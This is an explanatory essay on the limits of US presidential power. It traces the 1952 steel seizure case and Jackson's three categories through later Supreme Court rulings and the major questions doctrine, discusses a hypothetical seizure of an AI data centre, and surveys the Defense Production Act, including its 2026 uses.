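The steelworkers walked out at once. On 30 April the court of appeals suspended Pine's order by five votes to four, and the next day the union called off the strike at Truman's request. The government still held the mills and, for the moment, could raise wages.

On 3 May company and union leaders met at the White House and agreed in principle. During a break they learned that the Supreme Court had taken the case. The Court had left the government in possession of the mills but barred any change in pay until it ruled. The companies had had a reason to settle while Sawyer could impose a pay rise. Once he no longer could, they would not make concessions, and the talks broke down.

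Truman expected to win. He or Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices, and two of them, Robert Jackson and Tom Clark, had supported broad seizure powers as attorney general. Korman reports that Truman had privately asked Chief Justice Fred Vinson about the seizure beforehand, and that Vinson had told him the Court would probably uphold it. None of the justices withdrew from the case. William Rehnquist, a future chief justice who was then Jackson's clerk, later wrote that precedent did not settle the case and that the Court could easily have avoided the constitutional question.

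The Court heard argument on 12 and 13 May. John W. Davis, the Democratic candidate for president in 1924, spoke for the industry. He had defended government seizures as Wilson's solicitor general, but now he argued that a new presidential power would outlast the effects of a strike. The justices barely interrupted him, but they questioned Philip Perlman, Truman's solicitor general, almost from the start, often about the Taft–Hartley Act. When Perlman said that the country was at war, Jackson and Felix Frankfurter objected that Congress had not declared war.

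### Black's opinion and Vinson's dissent

On 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, which is short. In the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), he first agreed with Pine that the constitutional question could not wait. It was doubtful that the companies could recover their losses later, and the damage to a going business would be hard to measure. His argument on the president's power then runs as follows:

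1. The power to issue the order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.
2. No act of Congress gave Truman the power, expressly or by implication. Two statutes allowed a president to take property on certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947 Congress had also refused to make seizure a way of settling labour disputes.
3. No clause of the Constitution expressly gives a president such a power, so the government had to infer it from his powers taken together.
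4. The power of a commander in chief does not stretch that far. Courts have allowed commanders wide powers in a theatre of war, but keeping labour disputes from stopping production at home is a job for lawmakers.
5. The executive power does not cover the order either. A president carries out laws, and Truman had made one. Like a statute, his order gave reasons for a policy, laid the policy down and authorised an official to write further rules. It "directs that a presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President".
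6. Even if earlier presidents seized businesses without authority from Congress, Congress did not lose its exclusive power to make the laws.

Black wrote that Congress could authorise the taking of private property, including the mills, and could fix wages and working conditions. Truman lost because he had seized the mills without Congress's authorisation.

All five of the other justices in the majority wrote separately, and several thought Black's division between making and executing laws too rigid.

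Vinson's dissent, which Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton joined, is the longest of the opinions. He began with the government's sworn statements about what a stoppage would do to the war effort, which nobody had contradicted. Congress had ratified defence treaties and voted large sums for weapons, which required steel. In his view, the president's duty to execute the laws included keeping those programmes going. Truman had taken temporary control to keep things as they were, and had told Congress at once so that it could decide what to do next.

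Vinson then listed presidents who had acted before they had clear authority, which some never received. Korman names them as Washington, Adams, Jefferson, Monroe, Jackson, Lincoln, Hayes, Cleveland, Wilson and both Roosevelts. Washington had declared the country neutral in a European war while Congress was undecided, and Cleveland had sent troops into a railway strike. Theodore Roosevelt had planned to take over coal mines during a strike in 1902. The closest precedent was Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of North American Aviation, which Robert Jackson had defended as attorney general.

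Black held that a president executing the laws may use only the means Congress has chosen. Vinson thought it enough that Congress had chosen the ends, since it could not foresee every obstacle. They also disagreed about the Taft–Hartley Act. Black took the rejected amendment of 1947 as evidence that Congress did not want seizures in labour disputes. Vinson pointed out that under the Act a president "may" use its procedure, so Truman did not have to use it, and that no statute forbade him to seize the mills.

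Vinson's strongest argument against Black was from history, which Black dealt with in two sentences. But most of Vinson's examples were not seizures of private businesses, and the three takeovers of 1941 that Frankfurter found to lack legal authority are weak support for taking over most of an industry. Vinson's view of the defence programmes also has no obvious limit, because almost any large industry supplies something that Congress has paid for.

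### The strike and the shortage

Truman ordered Sawyer to return the mills the same day, and the steelworkers went on strike within hours. About 560,000 of them stayed out for 53 days.

On 10 June Truman went before Congress and asked for a law that would let him take the mills back, with fair payment for owners and workers. According to a note that the Truman Library (1952) attaches to the speech, the Senate rejected such a proposal 47 to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft–Hartley Act. Truman declined to use it.

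The administration then went back to section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. From 12 June it ordered steel directly from the mills, which dealt with one of the objections its lawyers had raised in April. By 19 July the newspapers expected a second seizure within a week, this time under a statute. On 24 July Truman called in Benjamin Fairless, the president of United States Steel, and Philip Murray, the head of the union, and told them to settle, which they did that afternoon. The threat of seizure was probably only part of the reason they settled, because the companies were also under pressure from smaller rivals that had already signed contracts.

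By Korman's figures, the workers got an increase of about 21 cents an hour in pay and benefits, and the companies got a price increase of $5.20 a ton. Both increases were close to those in the deal that had collapsed on 3 May. New employees had to join the union but could leave during a two-week period soon after they started.

It is harder to say whether Truman had been right about the danger. Korman puts the strike's losses at 21 million tons of steel and $400 million in wages, with more than 1.4 million people in other industries out of work, and reports that arms production fell by a third. By mid-June, plants making tanks, army trucks, mortar shells and bazooka rockets had closed or cut shifts. The Army's largest shell factory shut down on 22 July for lack of steel.

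Yet the strike did not cause the sudden halt in supplies for Korea that Truman had described in April. The companies and the union promised to keep producing steel for troops in combat, and some strikers returned to the mills in June to finish urgent orders. Truman told Congress on 10 June that "we should be able to meet our most critical military needs".

The best evidence on Truman's side is a March 1953 report by General James Van Fleet, who had commanded the American ground forces in Korea, that his troops had been short of ammunition in the summer and early autumn of 1952. Korman takes this from Truman's memoirs, and Truman had an interest in showing that the Court had put soldiers at risk. Some kinds of ammunition had also been scarce before the strike. Because it takes time to make steel into shells and ship them to the front, the strike is more likely to have worsened the shortage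 towards the end of that period than to have caused it.

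## What limits does the Youngstown decision set today?

Lawyers who argue about presidential power rarely begin with Justice Black's opinion in the steel case, although it was the opinion of the Court. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the case, only William O. Douglas joined Black in insisting that a president needs specific authority from a statute or the Constitution to seize a business. The other four justices in the majority, Felix Frankfurter, Robert Jackson, Harold Burton and Tom Clark, each left open some situation in which a president might act without a statute. The three dissenters would have given presidents much more latitude.

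Later courts have looked to the separate opinions instead, mostly Jackson's. FindLaw's *Implied Executive Powers* quotes the scholars Michael Stokes Paulsen and Luke Paulsen, who wrote in 2015 that every significant Supreme Court decision on the balance between president and Congress had cited Jackson's opinion.

### Jackson's three categories

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Jackson argued that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done about the same subject. He described three situations, a grouping he admitted was "somewhat over-simplified".

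A president's authority is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly approved the action, because it then includes the president's own powers and everything Congress can delegate. Courts presume that such an order is valid, and a challenger usually has to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power. Roosevelt's seizures under the Smith–Connally Act of 1943 are examples, provided he had made the findings the Act required.

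When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has to rely on the Constitution alone. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority or where nobody is sure which of them has it. Inaction by Congress may in practice invite the president to act. Jackson offered no firm test and expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory. The takeover of the railway lines to Annapolis in April 1861 is probably an example, since no statute yet covered it and troops could not get through to the capital.

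A president's power is weakest when acting against the express or implied will of Congress. The president can then rely only on the office's own constitutional power, minus whatever power Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold the order only by ruling that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because, although no statute prohibited Truman from seizing steel mills, Congress had provided other methods in the three laws he did not use.

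Jackson also rejected the argument that Truman could seize the mills as commander in chief. The government's lawyers had argued that having sent troops to Korea, the president could take the mills to keep them supplied with steel. Jackson found this alarming, because a president could then gain power over the country by sending its forces into a foreign war. The Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supporting armies, and even in wartime it allows the army to lodge soldiers in private houses only as the law prescribes. Jackson would have given a president wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but none to settle a lawful labour dispute at home.

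Justice Robert Jackson had defended the 1941 seizure of North American Aviation when he was Attorney General, but in his Youngstown concurrence he wrote that a judge can't treat an advocate's press statements as legal authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

### Practice, procedure and payment

Frankfurter gave more weight to history than Black did. He thought a long, systematic presidential practice that Congress knew about and nobody questioned could inform the meaning of the "executive Power" in the Constitution. His example was a 1915 case in which the Court accepted that presidents could temporarily withdraw public land from private claims, after they had done so 252 times in 80 years. For seizures of industry outside a declared war, the government could offer only the three from 1941.

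Frankfurter left open what a president could do if no legislation touched the subject, and whether a president could seize a business for a short, fixed period that would end automatically unless Congress approved. Burton similarly left open what a president could do when facing an imminent invasion or threatened attack.

Of the justices in the majority, Clark came closest to the government's view. He believed that the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave emergency, but he voted against Truman because of an 1804 case, *Little v. Barreme*. Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. On the president's instructions, the navy seized a ship called the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from one. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had the power to order this if Congress had passed no law on the subject. Since it had, the seizure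 was unlawful.

Clark concluded from this that the president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for the kind of crisis at hand, and that without one, the president's power depends on how serious the crisis is. For steel, he pointed to section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 as such a procedure. It covered a plant that "refuses or fails" to fill an order, while the 1940 law had covered only refusals. That broader wording weakens the Justice Department's doubts about using section 18 in a strike.

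Douglas argued that when the government seizes a plant, even for a week, it takes private property and must pay for it under the Fifth Amendment. Because only Congress can raise the revenue, he concluded that only Congress can authorise a seizure. A president could still seize a plant first, but the seizure would be unlawful unless Congress later ratified it. This would apply to any business and any emergency. No other justice joined Douglas's opinion, so his argument carries less weight in court than Jackson's scheme.

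### How later courts have used the scheme

The president won the first big test of the scheme, which arose from the settlement that freed the American hostages in Iran in January 1981. Dames & Moore, an American company, said that Iran's atomic energy organisation owed it about $3.4 million for studying the site of a nuclear plant. A court had attached Iranian property, holding it to pay any judgment the company won. Under the settlement, President Carter cancelled such attachments and ordered Iranian assets transferred out of the United States. President Reagan then suspended the lawsuits so that an international tribunal could hear the claims.

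Justice William Rehnquist, Jackson's former clerk, wrote the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). He found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 clearly authorized Carter's part, since it lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer. No statute let Reagan suspend lawsuits, but Rehnquist upheld the suspension too. He cited a 1949 law, often amended, for handling settlements of claims against foreign countries, and at least ten such settlements that presidents had made since 1952. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian agreement without passing even a resolution against it.

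In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), Justice Rehnquist treated Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum from explicit congressional approval to explicit congressional prohibition. He stressed that the decision was narrow and did not give presidents a general power to settle claims. The ruling would help a president who wanted to seize a factory only if Congress had accepted a comparable record of seizures.

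In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could limit a president in wartime. It held that the military commissions President George W. Bush had set up to try detainees broke rules Congress had enacted for military trials. In the most important footnote, which Opinio Juris' *Case of the Month Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) reprints, the Court wrote that whether or not a president could create the commissions alone, he "may not disregard limitations" that Congress has properly imposed under its own war powers. The government did not argue otherwise. *From Steel Mills to Military Commissions* points out that the majority did not focus on Jackson's categories, though Justice Anthony Kennedy used them in his separate opinion.

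Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Court was less willing to treat Congress's silence as consent. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States breached a treaty in its treatment of a Mexican prisoner. Bush issued a memorandum ordering the states to obey that ruling, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas 6–3, according to a summary from Oxford University Press. The government argued that Congress had acquiesced in this use of presidential power. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that none of its examples "remotely involved" a president turning an international obligation into domestic law that displaced state law, as SCOTUSblog's *States win over President on criminal law issue* reports. On that reasoning, a president who seized a company would need precedents that closely matched the seizure, rather than general examples of bold action like most of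 those in Vinson's dissent.

A president has won even against an act of Congress. A 2002 law directed the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any American born in Jerusalem who asked for it, and the executive refused because it took no position on sovereignty over the city. In June 2015 the Court ruled six to three for the executive, holding that the president alone has the power to recognise foreign states (SCOTUSblog, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*). Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's "direct defiance" of Congress in foreign affairs (excerpt published by the National Constitution Center).

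The Congressional Research Service thought the reasoning in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) could give the executive an advantage in later disputes over foreign affairs. That reasoning is much less useful for justifying the takeover of a domestic business, because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce, military supply and public spending.

### The major questions doctrine

Most presidents who want to control a company will cite a statute. But under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they read a law as granting power of vast economic or political importance. If the statute is vague, a court may find that Congress never approved the action, which leaves the president with only inherent power.

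The Court applied this reasoning to two measures against Covid-19. One was an order from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, that stopped landlords from evicting many tenants. The agency relied on a law that allowed regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease between states. In 2021 the Court found that law an insufficient basis for controlling relations between landlords and tenants across the country, with nearly $50 billion at stake.

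In 2022 the Court blocked a workplace vaccine rule that covered 84 million Americans. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had based the rule on its duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions". The dissenting justices in both cases thought Congress had used broad language so that agencies could deal with crises it could not foresee.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the tariffs, but only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, extending it to presidential emergency powers. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. The part of Roberts's opinion on the doctrine therefore lacks a majority, although majorities had applied it in earlier cases.

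The government's case rested on two words in the 1977 law, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. All six justices in the majority agreed that these words did not include a power to tax. The law lists nine things a president may do to foreign property, from investigating to prohibiting, and doesn't mention tariffs or duties. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it does so explicitly and usually sets limits, such as one statute's cap of 15 per cent for 150 days. In 1981 the same law had supported Carter's order because it listed the powers he used.

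Roberts, writing for himself, Gorsuch and Barrett, added that no president had used the 1977 law for tariffs in half a century. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts answered by quoting Robert Jackson's remark in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 law were still in force, including the one declared over the hostages in Iran. Gorsuch warned that if a court wrongly reads a doubtful law as granting power, Congress can hardly take that power back, since the president can veto the repeal.

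Kavanaugh would have made an exception for foreign affairs, because a president already has some constitutional power there and Congress often means to leave room for judgement. Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs, because the power to impose them in peacetime belongs to Congress alone. But he did not decide whether it covers other powers that touch on foreign affairs. A government that acted against a company on national security grounds would argue that it does, and might win votes beyond those of the three dissenters.

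### Can judges bend the categories?

In *The Sounds of Silence*, Alan Morrison (2013) argues that judges can put a case in whichever category they like by interpreting what Congress has not done. The justices counted Congress's failure to pass a seizure power against Truman in the steel case, but in *Dames & Moore* (1981) they counted its failure to object to the settlement in the president's favour. Yet Congress can stay silent for many reasons, and it hardly ever writes a law that simply forbids a president to do something.

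Morrison also makes a constitutional argument that inaction by Congress can't have more legal effect than a vote by one of its houses. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that a one-house vote cannot change anyone's legal rights, and Morrison was a lawyer on the winning side of that case. He agrees that Truman should have lost, but thinks the courts should decide such cases from first principles.

Frankfurter had already answered part of Morrison's criticism. He distinguished a subject Congress had never considered from one on which it had made a deliberate choice. In 1947 the House debated a power to seize struck industries and rejected it by more than three to one, and a Senate committee reported that it had also considered and rejected the idea. Jackson also relied on laws Congress had passed, with conditions Truman had not met. The criticism is therefore more damaging to *Dames & Moore* than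 to the steel case. It is also a good reason to distrust any claim that Congress has approved a seizure just by failing to stop it.

Another objection is that courts defer to the president in a real crisis. Jackson expected events to count for more than theory in the zone of twilight, and he described the presidency as "relatively immune from judicial review". The Court decided *Dames & Moore* about nine weeks after the company sued, when the agreement that had freed the hostages was at stake. *Revisiting Youngstown* also disputes the common view that Jackson's scheme settles conflicts between Congress and the commander in chief.

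However, the Court ruled against Truman while American troops were fighting in Korea, and against Bush during the campaign against al-Qaeda. Such a ruling need not leave the country unable to respond, because the president can ask Congress for authority. Congress authorised a new system of military commissions within months of *Hamdan*. According to Oxford University Press, the law professor Jack Balkin called the decision "democracy forcing" because it made the president seek support for departing from existing law.

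One objection to requiring Congress's approval is that Congress may refuse, as the Senate did in June 1952, or take too long. Judges in these cases did not have to decide what a president may do in the first hours of an attack on the United States. Justices Burton and Clark both left room for a president to act then, so the objection is most convincing in a short emergency and weakens as the weeks pass.

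### A data centre seized on inherent power alone

Suppose a president orders the Secretary of Defense to take over a privately owned data centre in Virginia where an AI company trains and runs its models. The order cites only the Constitution, so the president can't claim the approval of Congress, and the major questions doctrine doesn't apply unless the government's lawyers later rely on a statute.

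A court would next look at what Congress has done, and the outcome would depend heavily on the purpose of the seizure. If the Pentagon wanted the computers for its own work, it could use procedures Congress has provided, including the section of the Selective Service Act that Jackson and Clark cited, which is still in force. A president who ignored these procedures would be in much the same position as Truman, and even Clark's generous view of emergency power would not help.

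If the aim is to stop a dangerous model, the government has a better argument. The laws Jackson cited deal with supplies and strikes, and Congress's 1947 refusal to authorize seizures was also about strikes. The government could argue that Congress has not dealt with the problem of dangerous models. The owner would cite Frankfurter's list of seizure statutes as evidence that Congress keeps this power for itself. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

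If the judge accepted the government's argument, the president would still need some independent power. Past practice offers very little support, only the three seizures of 1941 and a seizure in 1952 that the Court struck down, so the president would have to rely on the emergency itself. If officials fear that someone might misuse the model next year, there is time to ask Congress. But suppose a foreign military has broken into the data centre and is using the model to attack the power grid, and soldiers enter the building and shut the machines down for two days. The president would have a good chance of winning that case. Burton expressly left such a case open, Clark would have weighed the gravity of the attack, and Jackson gave presidents the most freedom against foreign enemies. Only Black and Douglas would clearly have required a statute or, in Douglas's case, at least later ratification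 by Congress.

The president would probably lose in court if the government then kept the building for six months and ran the model for the Pentagon. The attack would be over, Congress would have had time to act, and the government would be using private property for its own supply. *Zivotofsky* would not help the president, because Congress plainly has power over military supply.

Even if the AI company sued at once and won, the ruling might come too late to stop the government from copying its model weights. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks, which would be enough time to copy the weights. A court could order officials to delete the copies, but the company would find it hard to check that they had.

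## What can a president order under the Defense Production Act?

Presidents usually cite the Defense Production Act (DPA) when they direct private industry. The current version does not let the government take possession of a business.

The Act had seven titles in 1950 and has three now, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

| Title | Subject | Status |
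| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation | In force, with an expiry date |
| II | Requisition and condemnation of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force, with an expiry date |
| IV | Wage and price controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
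| VII | Definitions, information, voluntary agreements and other general provisions | In force; a few sections never expire |

Title II was the part of the Act closest to the seizure laws of the Second World War. It let the president requisition equipment and supplies, and the materials or facilities needed to make them. The president could do this only if the need was immediate, no other source was available, and the government had already tried to get the property on fair terms. Congress let the title expire on 30 June 1953, a month before the armistice in Korea, and has never restored it. A president who wants to take over a company today needs authority from another law.

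### Priority orders and compelled contracts

Officials use section 101(a) far more than any other part of the Act. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* allows the president to require companies to put contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all their other work. To ensure that priority, the president may also compel any company capable of the work to accept the contract. The section excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to conscript workers.

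Presidents delegate these powers. President Obama's 2012 executive order assigns fuel and power to the Energy Department, medical supplies to the health department, and most industrial goods to the Commerce Department. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year under Commerce's rules. Each carries a notice that begins "This is a rated order certified for national defense use" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, 2019). The contractor must then place rated orders with its own suppliers, so a rating on a missile order also covers the order for its valves.

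Priority orders are rated either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated work, and a DX order goes ahead of DO orders as well. The Pentagon's leaders reserve DX for a few urgent programmes, such as the mine-resistant trucks of 2007.

A company must normally accept every rated order it receives, and it may not charge more or set different terms than it would for comparable unrated work, as FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* sets out. The exceptions are in the same regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13:

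- The company must reject an order if it cannot deliver by the requested date, but it has to offer the earliest date it can manage. Earlier promises to ordinary customers are no excuse.
- It must reject an order that would delay a rated order of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted.
- It may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment.
- It may refuse to supply goods it does not sell or a service it does not perform.
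- It may refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years.
- It may refuse a private buyer who makes the same item.

These exceptions do not apply if the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The company must respond within a set number of working days, though some emergency orders allow much less time.

The best-known recent priority order went to General Motors (GM). On 27 March 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators for Covid-19 patients, President Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make GM accept and prioritise ventilator contracts. On 8 April the health department announced a rated (priority) contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, and GM had delivered them by about the end of August.

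GM had never sold a ventilator, so it might have had grounds to refuse. But before Trump signed his memorandum, GM had begun converting a parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana, with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. The memorandum may have sped up the contract and helped GM get parts, but it did not force GM to make ventilators against its will.

### Penalties, limits and protection from lawsuits

A company that wilfully disobeys an order under Title I commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. For a large company, the injunction is the more serious threat, because a judge can impose much heavier fines for defying it.

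Section 104 bars officials from using the Act to impose wage or price controls unless Congress first authorises them by joint resolution. It also bars them from using Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president or a cabinet-level official personally approves.

Section 707 protects a company from damages and penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Without this protection, any customer whose delivery was late because of an order could sue the company.

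Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering about 90 airliners late during the Vietnam War, when military work had priority for engines and other parts. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict and held that the Act could excuse delays caused by informal government requests as well as formal priority ratings.

The section doesn't require the government to reimburse a company for its losses. Chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated orders, and veterans later sued them over its health effects. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to cover the companies' settlement costs.

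### Allocation and the civilian market

The same section lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used this power most heavily during the Korean War. Its Controlled Materials Plan, which ran from July 1951 to 1953, closely followed the War Production Board's system of the Second World War. Federal agencies submitted quarterly claims for steel, copper and aluminium. Officials compared the claims with expected supply and gave each programme a share. Manufacturers received allotments from those shares and passed part of them to their suppliers.

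Congress made it harder to use the Act on the civilian economy as a whole. Under section 101(b), the president must make two findings before the government may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting normal civilian supply so badly that it causes real hardship. An ordinary rated order for tank parts doesn't need these findings because it doesn't control the general distribution of a material.

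Allocation had largely fallen out of use before April 2020, when FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used it to restrict exports of five kinds of protective masks and gloves. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to comply with an allocation order and bars them from raising their prices because of it.

Section 101(c) sets a separate rule for energy. The president may require priority or allocation to "maximize domestic energy supplies", even without a link to a military contract. But the materials, equipment or services must be scarce, critical and essential to maintaining or expanding energy production, refining or transport, and there must be no other reasonable way to do this.

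### The Sable Offshore order

In March 2026 the Energy Department used these powers to order Sable Offshore, a Houston company, to reopen an oil pipeline in California. The pipeline spilled more than 120,000 gallons of crude at Refugio State Beach in 2015, according to *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil* (Farah, 2026). Under a consent decree, a settlement that a federal court approved in 2020, the operator could not restart it without the state fire marshal's approval. Sable later bought the pipeline and the offshore oilfield it served, but did not get that approval.

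In December 2025, Sable's lawyers asked the Energy Department to order the company to operate. Sable needed to start selling oil because it had bought the field from ExxonMobil with a $622 million loan, and ExxonMobil could take the field back if Sable did not restart production, according to KEYT's *Federal Judge Modifies Prior Court Agreement to Allow Continued Oil Production Locally*.

The Justice Department's lawyers prepared the ground in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), dated 3 March. "Allocate" usually means sharing out what already exists, so they had to explain how it could cover an order to produce. Their argument ran as follows:

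1. The president may allocate services as well as materials.
2. The Act defines services to include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the production of an industrial resource.
3. The power to allocate services therefore includes the power to allocate productive capacity, and so to make a company use that capacity.
4. A valid federal order overrides state laws that conflict with it.

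The Office of Legal Counsel added that courts probably could not review the finding of necessity, because the Act leaves it to what the president "shall deem" necessary or appropriate. The office cited a 2022 ruling by a federal judge in Texas that the allocation power had allowed the president to keep meat plants open during the pandemic. That precedent is fairly weak because, later the same year, the federal appeals court covering Texas found that the government had only encouraged the meat company Tyson to stay open and had never ordered it to.

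Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) on 13 March, and oil began to flow the next day. He directed Sable to start moving oil through the pipeline immediately and to put that work ahead of other ways of shipping it. He also told Sable's customers to use the pipeline rather than trucks or ships. The government bought nothing and left Sable and its customers to negotiate their own contracts.

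The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) justified the order by pointing out that more than 60 per cent of the oil refined in California came from overseas, much of it through the Strait of Hormuz. The department expected about 50,000 barrels a day from Sable. The Justice Department (2026) reported that the field was sending about 30,000 barrels a day by mid-May.

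California sued, and environmental groups called the order an abuse of executive power that undermined states' authority over their coasts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority*. Two federal judges in the same district have since taken different approaches to the Act.

On 14 July Judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County for refusing permits. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that she read the Act as a power to put some contracts ahead of others. Because Sable had not shown that it had any other contracts to displace, she reasoned, it could not claim that the county was stopping it from obeying the order. She did not decide whether the Act overrides state law.

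On 19 August Judge Stephen Wilson held that it can. He barred California's parks department from suing to stop the pipeline, and he changed the consent decree so that a federal agency replaced the fire marshal. But he fined Sable $1.449 million for restarting without the fire marshal's approval. Sable had argued that section 707 protected it from any penalty, but Wilson answered that the executive cannot use the Act to excuse a company from obeying a federal court.

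California appealed at once, and the first briefs were due in September and October. Goldberg found no appeals court ruling on whether the Act can override state regulation of energy projects. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, expects the government to have trouble because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The law professor James Coleman thinks the appeal could go either way.

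The government's best argument rests on the Act's very wide definitions. But if running a business is a "service" that the president can allocate, officials could order almost any company to operate, and a court might well want clearer words from Congress before accepting that. Title III also suggests that Congress expected to pay for more production, although the government could reply that those payments are for building new capacity and Title I is for using existing capacity. No judge has yet considered the broad reading in a case where the company did not want the order. Sable had asked for its order, and Tyson relied on the government's action to defend itself against lawsuits.

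### Money for new production

Under Title III, the government pays companies to expand. It can lend money, guarantee private loans, buy goods, promise to buy them later, or pay subsidies. A guaranteed order can persuade a company to build a plant for a product that too few private customers want. In July 2025 the Pentagon also used this title to buy shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, although the Act does not mention share purchases.

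Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Most of that was a single $10 billion grant for the pandemic. For 2027 the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions and $6.4 billion for critical materials.

The president must personally find that certain conditions exist before the government makes purchases or gives subsidies under the act. Spending more than $50 million on any one shortage requires an act of Congress. But the president can waive these requirements in a declared national emergency, or on finding that a shortage would severely harm national defence. Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and Trump used it for a series of energy programmes in April 2026.

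On 22 October 2026 Trump authorised the Pentagon to spend Title III money to expand oil production and refining. His memorandum named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The administration said the money would lower fuel prices, but experts were sceptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

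### Information and voluntary agreements

Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies, by regulation or subpoena, where "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Act. Officials can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. They must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data. Most of what they collect must stay confidential. Wilfully refusing to comply carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying a Title I order.

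The Commerce Department mostly uses this power to survey the industries that supply the military. In November 2026, the department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back 3D printing in defence work, Newsroom America reported. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the same section of the act.

Section 708 lets the president bring competing companies together to draw up a voluntary agreement. Companies that agree on who will make what, or share their production plans, normally risk breaking antitrust law, but a company that acts within an approved agreement has a defence if sued. Before an agreement is approved, the Attorney General must consult the Federal Trade Commission and find that no plan less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. FEMA set up such an agreement for medical supplies in August 2020.

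The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Trump made that finding on 11 June 2026, after the war with Iran had strained US stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). He wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a memorandum that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). This is the wording of section 708, so the finding, which did not itself order any production, was very probably a step towards letting arms makers plan together.

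### What counts as national defence

Almost every power in the Act depends on the phrase "national defense", which Congress has defined very broadly. The definition covers military production, energy, aid to foreign armed forces, homeland security, stockpiling, space "and any directly related activity". Congress added preparation for disasters such as hurricanes in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. A bill now before the Senate would add housing.

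Administrations have freely used the discretion the Act gives them. Biden used it to speed up deliveries of baby formula and to support clean energy. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber 2026) points out that Congress's statement of policy in the Act favours renewable energy. Farber, a law professor, jokingly suggests that a truly socialist president would find the Act useful.

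### Expiry dates and the bill to renew the Act

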